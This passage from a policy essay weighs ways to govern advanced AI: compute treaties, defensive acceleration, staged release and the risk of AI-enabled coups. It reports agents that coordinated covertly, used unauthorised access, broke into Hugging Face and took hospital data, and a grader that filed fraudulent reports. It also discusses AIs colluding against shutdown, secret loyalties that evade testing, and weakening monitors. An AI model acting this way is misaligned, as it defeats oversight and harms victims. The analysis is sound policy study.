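- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. That is below what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, at about 4 × 10^24.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Anything smaller would be free.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.
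- Research that could lead to superintelligence would be illegal. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers.

The limits would soon fail without the research ban, though the ban looks like the most intrusive part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years and would no longer be monitored.

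Nobody would have superintelligence under this treaty. Companies could keep using existing models and build specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars, but two governments would have the power to forbid other AI development. They would enforce the treaty with sanctions at first and, if necessary, by disrupting a rogue project. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They respond that the current path could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence, and they suggest keeping the authority narrow and multilateral.

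The treaty would be narrower than Bostrom's Panopticon, because inspectors would watch data centres and perhaps tens of thousands of researchers rather than everyone. But the council could extend the research ban to other approaches to AI with the agreement of only a few governments. The treaty might also end in a single project, since one suggested condition for lifting the halt is a globally monitored project to develop AI, after years of success in alignment research.

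New training methods could force the monitoring to widen. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes ways for distant groups of chips to train a model together while exchanging far less data, in some cases 500 times less. Startups had already trained models with about 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Someone could use such methods to split a large run into pieces that each look harmless, or to train a model on a network with no central off switch. But the models trained this way were weaker than others of their size, and Kryś and colleagues expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead. In 2025, therefore, these methods weakened the monitoring scheme but did not provide a way around it.

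Timing may be the bigger problem. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would also have to control how people run it. The best models of December 2026 can already break into well-defended networks, so a treaty signed now would probably have to restrict use as well as training. Aguirre's proposal would cap the computing power for both, partly through limits built into the chips, and steer developers towards tools that don't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

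### What one developer can miss

A single project would also be a single point of failure. If its training or monitoring were flawed, no other developer would be working in a different way, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose the mistake. This matters a great deal if people can survive the first serious failures and learn from them, but hardly at all in the racing model, where the first AI determines the whole outcome.

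OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best evidence so far of how well a leading developer notices such failures on its own. In May, AI agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another inside the company's systems. A team at OpenAI saw signs of this late that month, along with internet access the agents were not meant to have, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. They rebuilt the affected system and resumed the tests. The agents set up their message board again within days and went on to break into Hugging Face.

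Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. An OpenAI security alert went off on the 19th, but the company did not connect its own agents with the attack until the 20th. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but had not been running it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

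Other cases took longer to come to light. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 incidents by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose most of them until months later. The four newest all dated from June, and the company did not know about three of them until August or September. In one, a model got around access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 outside organizations of misaligned activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

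Developers do not always disclose the incidents they discover. In September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not made the episode public (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The company said in a statement that it had considered the episode similar to ones it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such episodes (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

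OpenAI's account describes gaps in monitoring coverage and poor communication between teams, which monopolies and government agencies have too. Supporters of a single project could still plausibly blame the race, because a company without rivals might have run its monitors everywhere and investigated the first warning before resuming tests. The outsiders who helped were mostly not rival AI developers but a victim of the attack and independent researchers. A single project would therefore most need to preserve outside access, which would be difficult if it were also a national security secret.

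OpenAI is not unusual in having incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the independent evaluator METR, includes 21 from Anthropic's recent reports on its own models and only three from an OpenAI blog post. These numbers mainly reflect what each company had published, and are little evidence of whose models behave worse.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. OpenAI's later checks relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company found this reasoning can reveal substantially less about misbehaviour in its newer Astra model.

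### Whether AI systems would check one another

If humans can't keep up, many AI systems could perhaps watch each other, as rival states and companies do now. Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from advanced AI, thinks people will have to rely on AI for protection from AI, much as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. But Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that rival systems may have learned in broadly similar ways. If the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals. Each could prefer sharing control to having humans retrain it or shut it down.

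The Hugging Face incident gives this some support. Agents with different tasks divided up the work, traded help and adopted one another's goals. One hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But according to OpenAI, a security alert exposed the operation, not a report from a dissenting agent.

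Most of the activity came from copies of one model, and OpenAI thinks they learned to collaborate from training in which agents were supposed to work together. Systems from rival companies might trust each other less. The agents in the incident were also trying to pass a test, not to overthrow anyone. So the incident shows that having many agents is not a safeguard by itself, but it is weak evidence about what rival AIs would do.

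AI monitors that are separate from the agents they watch look more promising, as OpenAI's retrospective check suggests, but they can also fail. In the hospital data case, an automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct, and in October Forlini reported that another of OpenAI's graders had tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

AI systems also need to be similarly capable to check one another. Cotra expects that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability, leaving people to rely on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI. Keeping several companies at a similar level would prevent this, but it would also intensify competition and leave less time for safety. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather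 than the company. A third party would have to verify that companies met each requirement.

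## Could defence and wide access do the work instead?

Restricting access to AI reduces the number of people who could cause a disaster. The alternative is to keep access wide and make each attempt less likely to succeed, or less damaging if it does. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which AI systems people build and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They proposed that societies also learn to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. A bank, for example, might make stolen passwords useless, fix the software flaws a hacker would exploit, and keep backups so that it can reopen the next morning.

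### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin proposed the best-known programme of this kind, d/acc, in late 2023. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) describes the idea as building technologies that favour defence without handing more power to central authorities. He expects that where attack is easy, parties will fight until the strongest one rules, so he thinks people who want freedom should want defence to be easy.

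His main example is a pandemic in 2042. Officials have the sequence of a new virus, and a software update already lets pocket air testers detect it. Any modern medical facility should be able to make a vaccine within weeks from open-source instructions. Most people do nothing special, because buildings already filter the air. About 60% wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Two months later the outbreak is over.

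Cooperation from 60% of people could be enough to stop an outbreak when combined with filtered air. An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose each case would normally infect three people, filtered air halves transmission, and the 60% who cooperate cut their share of the remaining transmission by 70%. Each case then infects 3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.87 others. Filters alone would leave 1.5 and precautions alone 1.74, so neither would be enough alone. If each case would normally infect eight people, the same measures would leave 2.3, and the virus would keep spreading.

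Buterin thinks the programme fails if any part of it is dropped. Decentralised technology without defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and taking power permanently. Defence under central control fails when the central authority is the source of the danger. His example is Covid, which he thinks may have come from government-funded research, and which the World Health Organization took years to describe as airborne. And a society that defends itself by halting progress falls behind anyone who breaks the halt.

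Someone also has to pay for defence. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admires the vision but asks how it would change the market, which supplies too little safety because most of the benefit goes to people who didn't buy it. He points out that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin has promoted quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred people giving $1 each bring a project $10,000, while one person giving $100 brings it only $100. Buterin concedes that this can become a popularity contest in which obscure but essential work gets nothing. Quadratic funding improves how people spend money on defence, but the large sum needed to top up their donations still has to come from somewhere else.

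Buterin was most persuaded by AI safety researchers who said there might not be time for this approach. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, they argued, speeding up good technology isn't enough, and someone also has to slow down dangerous technology. He would start with legal liability for harm. Liability could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give everyone a reason to secure their computers. If that were too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies signed an authorization every week, which would have to cover either all the chips or none of them.

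This gives the bodies a large power to forbid. They couldn't favour a friendly company or exempt an army, but since all three must sign, any one of them could halt most of the world's AI by refusing. So even d/acc includes a central power to halt AI, held in reserve, although it is much narrower than Bostrom's Panopticon. Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

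### How long a buffer lasts

This fall in cost is also why Helen Toner rejects indefinite nonproliferation in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes the cost of training the world's best model, which keeps rising, from the cost of reproducing a given ability, which drops quickly once somebody has achieved it. A government can monitor the frontier by watching a few enormous data centres, but if it worries about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox, it has to watch more and more people with less and less equipment.

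Toner compares this to a world in which an atomic bomb needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large garden is a suspect because soil contains traces of uranium. Controlling real uranium has been hard even with a physical bottleneck to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* lists an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation among what that has required.

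Toner would use the adaptation buffer, the delay before an ability spreads, to prepare. Companies can lengthen this delay by holding back open release for a while, which she supports. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous ability earlier, so that preparations start before any model has it.

The length of a buffer depends partly on how fast AI gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 now would cost $100 in about 1.8 years, since 13^1.8 ≈ 100.

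The answer depends on the rate staying constant, but the rate varies a lot. In one of Epoch's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year. The table shows how long the cost of a task takes to fall to $100 at each rate.

| What the task costs at first | Falling 13-fold a year | Falling 80-fold a year |
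|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 11 months | 6 months |
| $10,000 | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |
| $1 million | 3.6 years | 2.1 years |
| $37 million | 5 years | 2.9 years |

If costs fall at Epoch's average rate, making an attack ten times more expensive delays it by only 11 months. A defence that takes five years to build would be ready in time only if the attack cost at least $37 million at first.

These are running costs, and they apply only if the attacker can get a suitable model. Sometimes cost is no obstacle from the start. The fastest successful run on Britain's hardest simulated network used about $50 of computing, so the only buffer against break-ins like that comes from keeping the model, or its hacking ability, away from attackers. The calculation also doesn't measure how fast a hospital or a power grid can adapt.

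### Whether institutions can keep up

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. They want to reform slow institutions and ask, for example, how clinical trials could become faster and more efficient.

On this view, slow organisations will hold back AI's effects, but the same organisations also have to provide most of the defence. A hospital has to find money for new software, check that it works with old equipment and train its staff. A criminal group can skip these steps and switch to a better model in an afternoon. Slow institutions may therefore delay AI's benefits more than its misuse.

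American infrastructure gives some reason to worry. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) conclude in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the infrastructure's core functions faster than anyone can guard against the risks. This means operators are adding new weak points while they still have old ones to fix.

Toner claims that effort spent on adapting will do more good than effort spent on clamping down, and this seems right for any ability that will spread anyway. Her suggestions for cybersecurity include training infrastructure operators, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning for recovery after a major attack, though she presents these as sketches by a non-specialist. She does not claim that buffers will be long enough, and she wouldn't like humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

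### Two head starts

In April 2026, Anthropic gave software defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, then the strongest model at hacking, instead of releasing it to everyone. The aim was to let them find and fix weaknesses before attackers had anything comparable.

A temporary concentration of capability made this possible. If Anthropic had published the model's weights on the first day, attackers and defenders would have started looking for security holes at the same time, and an attacker needs only one. The concentration was modest, because Anthropic had no authority over the defenders and no power to stop a rival from building a similar model. But it decided who counted as a defender, and everyone else had to wait for those defenders to issue fixes.

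The results so far are mixed. Early access may have contributed to the record run of software fixes since June, though other models and tools may have helped too. AI-assisted attacks have risen since September, about when Toner's theory would predict, because a half-year buffer that opened in April would close around October. But the attackers used known weaknesses, which suggests that the bottleneck is installing fixes, and that giving experts a longer head start at finding holes would do little to speed up installation. A published fix can even help attackers, because it shows them where to look on machines that don't have it yet.

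Cryptography is a harder case because the knowledge itself is dangerous. Two sets of findings became known at the end of 2026, and their discoverers handled them in opposite ways.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper described a new attack. Because the work was public, a panel of outside cryptographers could examine it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack did not break the American standards. The panel expected the attack to improve, but advised everyone to keep moving to the new encryption. In this case, openness helped the defence and gave criminals little to use.

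The other findings, which concern encryption in use now, remain secret. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They had told the US government, which urged a faster switch to newer encryption but saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

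Secrecy probably did help the defence in this case. Banks, phone makers and governments need years to replace their encryption, and a published method could have reached thieves long before they finished. With the warning, defenders could learn what to do without the method being revealed to attackers. But outsiders can't check how serious the problem is, and whoever knows the weakness could exploit it. The New York Times reported, according to a summary on Digg (2026), that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency protects American communications, but it also spies on foreign ones. Secrecy also doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded and can decrypt later.

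The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure of ways to break encryption but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). Keeping a discovery secret gives people time to replace the vulnerable encryption, but that time could end without warning if another laboratory makes the same discovery. It therefore makes sense to replace the encryption quickly rather than rely on the secret lasting.

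In both cases a few people had to know first, but they didn't have to rule anyone, and more than one company could take part. The approach depends on a discoverer who is willing to help. It also conflicts with releasing the best models openly as soon as they exist, because defenders would then get no head start.

### Many AIs and no master

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Ramez Naam (2026), a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, makes a broader case for spreading AI widely, which he calls plural AI. He contrasts it with a singleton, one extremely powerful AI that the most trustworthy people happened to build first. He admits that a plural world would have accidents and malicious use, but argues that it would avoid the concentration of power behind some of the last century's greatest catastrophes. He puts the burden of proof on those who think AI is different, and wants evidence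 from them rather than thought experiments.

In a later interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) gives a more practical reason for wide access. It lets people secure their own sites, including the people a staged release leaves out. Staged release and wide access are compatible if defenders get access first and everyone else gets it months, rather than years, later. Naam doesn't insist that every model be open. He thinks competition between several closed companies is already much safer than a single laboratory, and that open weights add to the benefit.

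His historical argument is less convincing. Rod Deyo, a reader of the July essay, replied that diversity isn't automatically good, and gave a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a counterexample. Two of Naam's examples, the printing press and the mobile phone, turned out well, but they never let a small group kill millions of people, so they are weak evidence about a technology that might. It is also hard to decide which side has the burden of proof, because humanity might not recover from either a catastrophe or a lasting tyranny.

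Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself "could pose a material extinction risk", so his dispute with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is mostly about facts. Toner limits her argument in a similar way. Her buffers are meant for misuse, which people have long experience of adapting to, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against machines more capable than their makers.

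Even without a hostile AI, a plural world depends on power staying spread out. In a 2023 passage that Nielsen quotes, Buterin worried that a balance among many AIs is "an inherently unstable equilibrium", because many markets turn into natural monopolies and the strongest AI might improve itself and pull ahead. Nielsen thought Buterin was probably right.

Buterin returned to the problem in *Balance of Power* (December 2025). If an organisation with twice the resources makes more than twice the progress, its lead grows every year. Large organisations used to lose some of this advantage because they were clumsy and because their ideas leaked out as employees left and rivals copied their products. Automation now reduces the clumsiness, since a few people can run something huge, and proprietary software reduces the leaks, since customers can use a product without being able to study or change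 it. He therefore wants policies that make technology spread faster, such as common standards and rules that let competitors connect to a dominant company's products. D/acc would make it safer for many people to have that much power. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that his answer to Plan C also includes wider defensive capacity and more access to open-weight AI.

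AI capabilities were still spreading quickly in December 2026, when the best open-weight models were only about three months behind the public closed ones. But this spread won't keep power balanced if a few months' lead comes to matter as much as Cotra expects.

### The problem of biology

Defence looks weakest against engineered diseases. A software company can send a fix to a billion machines overnight, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and the virus keeps spreading in the meantime. Deaths from a disease also can't be reversed, whereas a bank can restore lost data from a backup.

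Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that are trivial to make and could threaten civilisation. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, he thinks the only sensible way to govern them is probably to avoid discovering them, and d/acc includes no account of how to do that. This is Bostrom's "easy nukes" problem again, and faster progress makes it worse, since defensive research could turn up such a recipe by accident.

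Timing is also a problem for defence. Buterin sets his well-defended city in 2042, but Toner thought the buffer for one biological danger had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests there was more time than Toner feared, at least until mid-2025.

Defenders of d/acc can reply that much of the protection doesn't depend on knowing the threat in advance. Filtered air and stockpiled masks work against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet, so governments could pay for them now. Toner also suggests antivirals that work against many viruses. None of these defences requires anyone to find the attacker first, which is an advantage over surveillance that has to work every time.

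This works well against diseases that spread through the air at a moderate rate, but poorly against one as contagious as the virus in the second calculation above, or one that spreads by another route. For those, the best chance is to stop the attacker from making the pathogen, by screening DNA orders and keeping the most dangerous biological abilities out of widely available models. Suppliers that don't screen can undercut those that do, and developers that remove safeguards may attract users, so even a decentralised defence against pathogens needs an authority that can forbid both practices, much as a drug regulator can forbid the sale of a drug.

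## How could protection against catastrophe become lasting rule by a few?

Limited powers stay limited partly because anyone who wants to exceed them needs many people to cooperate. If the director of a drug regulator tried to take over the government, the staff would refuse to help, the police would arrest the director, and the army would have no reason to take the director's side. AI could make those people unnecessary, and an authority created to prevent a catastrophe might then be able to grow into general rule.

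### Why rulers have needed other people

Even dictators need soldiers, police, censors and officials. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) points out that a dictator can trust none of them. They may shirk, steal, leak or conspire, and the most capable are the most dangerous, since a general who wins wars is also well placed to lead a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to choose loyal but mediocre subordinates, and to govern badly as a result. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI gives dictators two ways to deal with this problem. They can use it to watch subordinates more closely, for example by flagging a change in a local official's spending, or to replace them.

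Democracies also rely on other people's cooperation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. This protection could fail even if an army were only partly automated. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept everyone else from intervening.

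A shortage of staff also limits what elected leaders can do. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limits constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those limits. Forethought argues that AI could strengthen a leader even if no law changes, because governments often lack the people to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce neglected laws against political opponents. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states funded by taxes on AI companies may also depend less on their citizens.

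Gunitsky's title suggests some doubt that the plan will work for dictators. He opens with a Stanisław Lem story about a robot king who extends himself through his whole capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but then his own dreams conspire against him. A ruler who replaced the army with AI would have a similar problem if the AI were misaligned, and after OpenAI's incidents in 2026 nobody can safely assume that large groups of agents will do as they are told. But this risk protects people from such a ruler only while alignment remains unsolved, because the research that would prevent an AI takeover would also make AI more dependable for a dictator.

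### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

Forethought identifies three things that would make a coup easier if AI surpassed the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking: AI workforces loyal to a leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

An AI workforce could become openly loyal to whoever runs an institution without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to deploy robot soldiers because a war may be coming. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will follow illegal orders. In another scenario, an AI company trains its automated engineers to follow any legal instruction. Some human engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers object that these would reduce productivity.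 The automated engineers will then help a chief executive tamper with the next generation of AI, provided no law forbids it.

An AI system with a secret loyalty seems to serve its institution while working for someone else. A chief executive could have a company's AI researchers build such a loyalty into the next models, which would build it into their successors, and eventually into the systems the company sold to the army. The army might test those systems thoroughly and still find nothing, because by then the models could be working to pass the tests. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them, but Forethought noted in 2025 that this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover.

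Exclusive access means a few people can use far stronger AI than anyone else. The number of leading projects could shrink as costs rise, as AI speeds up AI research, or as governments merge projects. Access could also narrow within a project. Many employees now need the newest models for their work, but if AI does the research, perhaps only senior leaders will need access. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system. Its leaders could use them to hack into an automated army, or to design and build weapons in secret, which has so far been almost impossible because it takes too many people.

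All three could work together. In a scenario set in 2030, the US government puts all frontier development under one authority, and its director gradually replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has his AI make all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers cannot detect this loyalty because no other organisation has comparable AI. When the president later tries to escalate a conflict abroad, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House. Military leaders cannot override the robots, and he declares himself head of state.

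### What centralising for safety would make worse

Forethought thinks a single project would worsen the problem of secret loyalties. Nobody outside would know as much about how to create or detect them, and the project's own audits would be unreliable because the AI doing them might be disloyal too. If several companies had similar capabilities, their systems could monitor one another, in the army for example. With one supplier, a hidden loyalty or a security hole would affect every system at once.

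Exclusive access would also become more likely, because there would be fewer independent developers and a project without competitors would have less reason to share its best models. Restricting access to prevent misuse has the same effect, even if several companies survive. Forethought proposes sharing dangerous capabilities with several parties that can watch each other, such as auditors, safety institutes, and both the executive and the legislature. This would keep the capabilities from terrorists without giving any one official sole access.

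Centralising AI development seems to do less to help a leader make AI workforces openly loyal to them. A president could demand obedient systems from five companies as well as from one, although with five, someone is more likely to refuse and tell the press. An authority that could only forbid dangerous training runs would add least to the danger, because it would have no superhuman AI of its own.

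Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks from AI. But people will probably make that judgement in a crisis. A pandemic or the threat of war could prompt a government to deploy AI quickly under emergency powers with little oversight, and leaders might not give them up afterwards.

### How such rule could last

Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, the generals rebel, the population stops cooperating or a foreign army invades. AI could make each of these less likely to end a regime. Forethought suggests that a ruler could replace even close allies with loyal systems and keep the economy running through a general strike. A country with a large enough lead in AI might come to dominate all others, leaving no foreign rival. The ruler's death might not matter much, because AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's goals. 80,000 Hours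 adds that such power would probably reinforce itself, because rulers would use their advantage in AI to secure the regime.

Some security measures would be equally useful to a tyrant. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model and checking it regularly, so that nobody can tamper with the model unnoticed. A ruler could use the same method to make sure that nobody turned the AI protecting the regime against it.

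Still, a regime that is hard to overthrow is not necessarily permanent. If it has a 2% chance of falling each year, it has an even chance of falling within about 34 years. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, it would need a yearly chance of falling of about 0.007%, almost 300 times lower. The rulers would have to prevent nearly every kind of failure, including quarrels among themselves and faults in their AI. Nobody knows whether that is possible. But a regime that lasted only a century could make many changes that later people could not undo, especially if it ruled while humanity was deciding how to use superintelligence.

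### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published through Forethought's newsletter, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future if superintelligence arrives this century and people solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance of both conditions being met would put the overall chance at about 14%, leaving aside any coups with misaligned AI.

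The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Most of the risk involves heads of government. Routes involving only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

A single Western project could therefore reduce or increase the risk of lasting rule by a few. If it widened the lead over China, an autocracy would be less likely to overtake the democracies. But it would also bring the head of government and the leading developers together, and nonplus's main reason for thinking that a company acting alone would fail is that the two are separate.

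nonplus produced the numbers by combining gut estimates with a simple model, which itself takes more detailed gut estimates as its inputs, and describes the ranges as wide. Breaking a judgement into parts can reveal inconsistencies, but it adds no evidence about how governments will behave once they have superintelligence, and no past case is close enough to test the result. The 23% is one informed person's opinion. The reasoning about routes is more useful than the total, because other people can examine it without sharing the author's intuitions.

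### Weighing catastrophe against rule by a few

An invented example shows what a decision to centralise depends on. Suppose centralising lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10% but raises the chance of lasting rule by a few from 10% to 30%. The chance of a free future, the only other outcome, then falls from 70% to 60%. Let a free future be worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and rule by a few 1 − *L*, where *L* is the share of the future's value lost under such rule.

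Without centralisation, the expected value is 0.7 + 0.1(1 − *L*), or 0.8 − 0.1*L*. With it, the expected value is 0.6 + 0.3(1 − *L*), or 0.9 − 0.3*L*. Centralising is better only if *L* is below one half.

| Share of value lost under rule by a few | Expected value without centralising | Expected value with centralising |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.775 | 0.825 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
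| 100% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 120% (worse than the catastrophe) | 0.68 | 0.54 |

The threshold is the fall in the chance of catastrophe divided by the rise in the chance of lasting rule, here 10 points divided by 20, or 0.5. If good checks kept the rise to 5 points, the threshold would be 2, and centralising would be worthwhile even if rule by a few were as bad as the catastrophe. If the project cut the chance of catastrophe by only 2 points while raising the chance of lasting rule by 20, centralising would be worthwhile only if such rule lost less than a tenth of the future's value.

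Reducing the risk of catastrophe can also raise the risk of rule by a few. Suppose that all the catastrophes in the example come from misalignment, and that nonplus's 23% applies whenever alignment succeeds. Raising the chance of success from 80% to 90% would then raise the chance of rule by a few from 18.4% to 20.7%, even if it changed nothing about who controlled the AI. Alignment would still be well worth achieving, but somebody also has to decide whom the aligned systems obey.

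### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

The example assumes that catastrophe would destroy all of the future's value, but it might destroy only a share, *C*. Centralising is then the better choice when *L* is less than half of *C*. So, given these probabilities, a supporter of centralisation has to believe that a takeover by people would be less than half as bad as the catastrophe.

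In *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post accompanying their report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe AI takeover and AI-enabled coups as closely parallel, since in both superhuman AI seizes power, either for itself or for a small group. They consider the risk of a coup about as important as the risk of AI takeover and much more neglected, and think that one person ruling the world might be even worse than AI ruling it.

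Whether rule by a few people would be better than rule by a misaligned AI depends heavily on what the AI would want, which nobody knows. There are good reasons to expect human rule to be better. Most people, even ruthless ones, want somebody to be happy, and, as Bostrom noted, automation would make it cheap to support everyone. A misaligned AI might have no interest in happiness. But people who seize absolute power are not a random sample of humanity. Some would be vengeful or cruel, and could keep their enemies alive to punish them. An AI that merely wanted resources would have no such motive, and one whose training had only partly failed might still care somewhat about human welfare.

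Others don't think the distinction matters much. *New 80k problem profile*, a post about the 80,000 Hours article on power concentration, mentions two complaints that its author has heard. The first is that most takeovers would involve both people and AI seeking power, so it would be hard to tell at the time which of them was taking over. The second is that most of the future's value would be lost in either case, even if the answer became clear later. For someone who accepts the second complaint, *L* and *C* are both close to 1, and centralising in the example makes things worse because it raises the total chance of losing nearly everything from 30% to 40%.

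People may also disagree because they value different things. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably think a safe, prosperous dictatorship loses a third of what matters, since almost everyone would survive. Another person, concerned mainly with what humanity could become over thousands of years, might put the loss at 95%, because so many possibilities would depend on a few rulers' tastes. In the example, the first person should support centralisation and the second should oppose it, although they agree on every probability.

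### Checks that could accompany centralisation

If a government decides to centralise anyway, Forethought wants it to centralise as little as possible, and prefers a partnership with private companies to nationalisation. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the project, and no official inside it could make the most important decisions alone. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar also favoured giving several branches of government the best AI systems, because a legislature without them might not understand what it was supposed to oversee.

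Several technical measures would make secret loyalties harder to create. Different teams would control different stages of development, and more than one person would review every piece of code. Auditors would see the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and its full history of changes. Forethought stresses that these rules must also bind senior executives, who pose the greatest threat.

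Armies would buy AI from several independent developers. No single person would command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and each weapon would have an off switch that did not depend on the AI's judgement. Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens.

The most important check would be AI that refuses to help with a coup. If this worked, robot soldiers might defend a constitution more reliably than human ones. But somebody has to decide what the AI should do when the president and the courts disagree about what the law requires. If it follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people have too much power. If it always defers to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it interprets the rules itself, it might accept a legal loophole nobody foresaw. Forethought has no complete solution,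 and recommends testing the rules against a very large number of strange and controversial cases. A misaligned AI that can reject its commander's orders might also reject an order to stop.

A leader trying to seize power could remove many of these checks. Forethought replies that one party can't easily remove all of them. For example, a government can't change a supplier's contract terms on its own. Forethought also thinks many leaders would only try to seize power if they had an easy opportunity, so modest obstacles could prevent a large share of attempts. That seems plausible for a chief executive who never planned a coup, but less so for a head of government who has already begun to ignore the courts.

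AI could also help citizens. Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a good scenario in which people use AI agents to check what politicians say against the evidence and their past statements. This would make it harder to win an election by lying, but it would not stop someone who no longer needed to win elections.

### What the White House Accord provides

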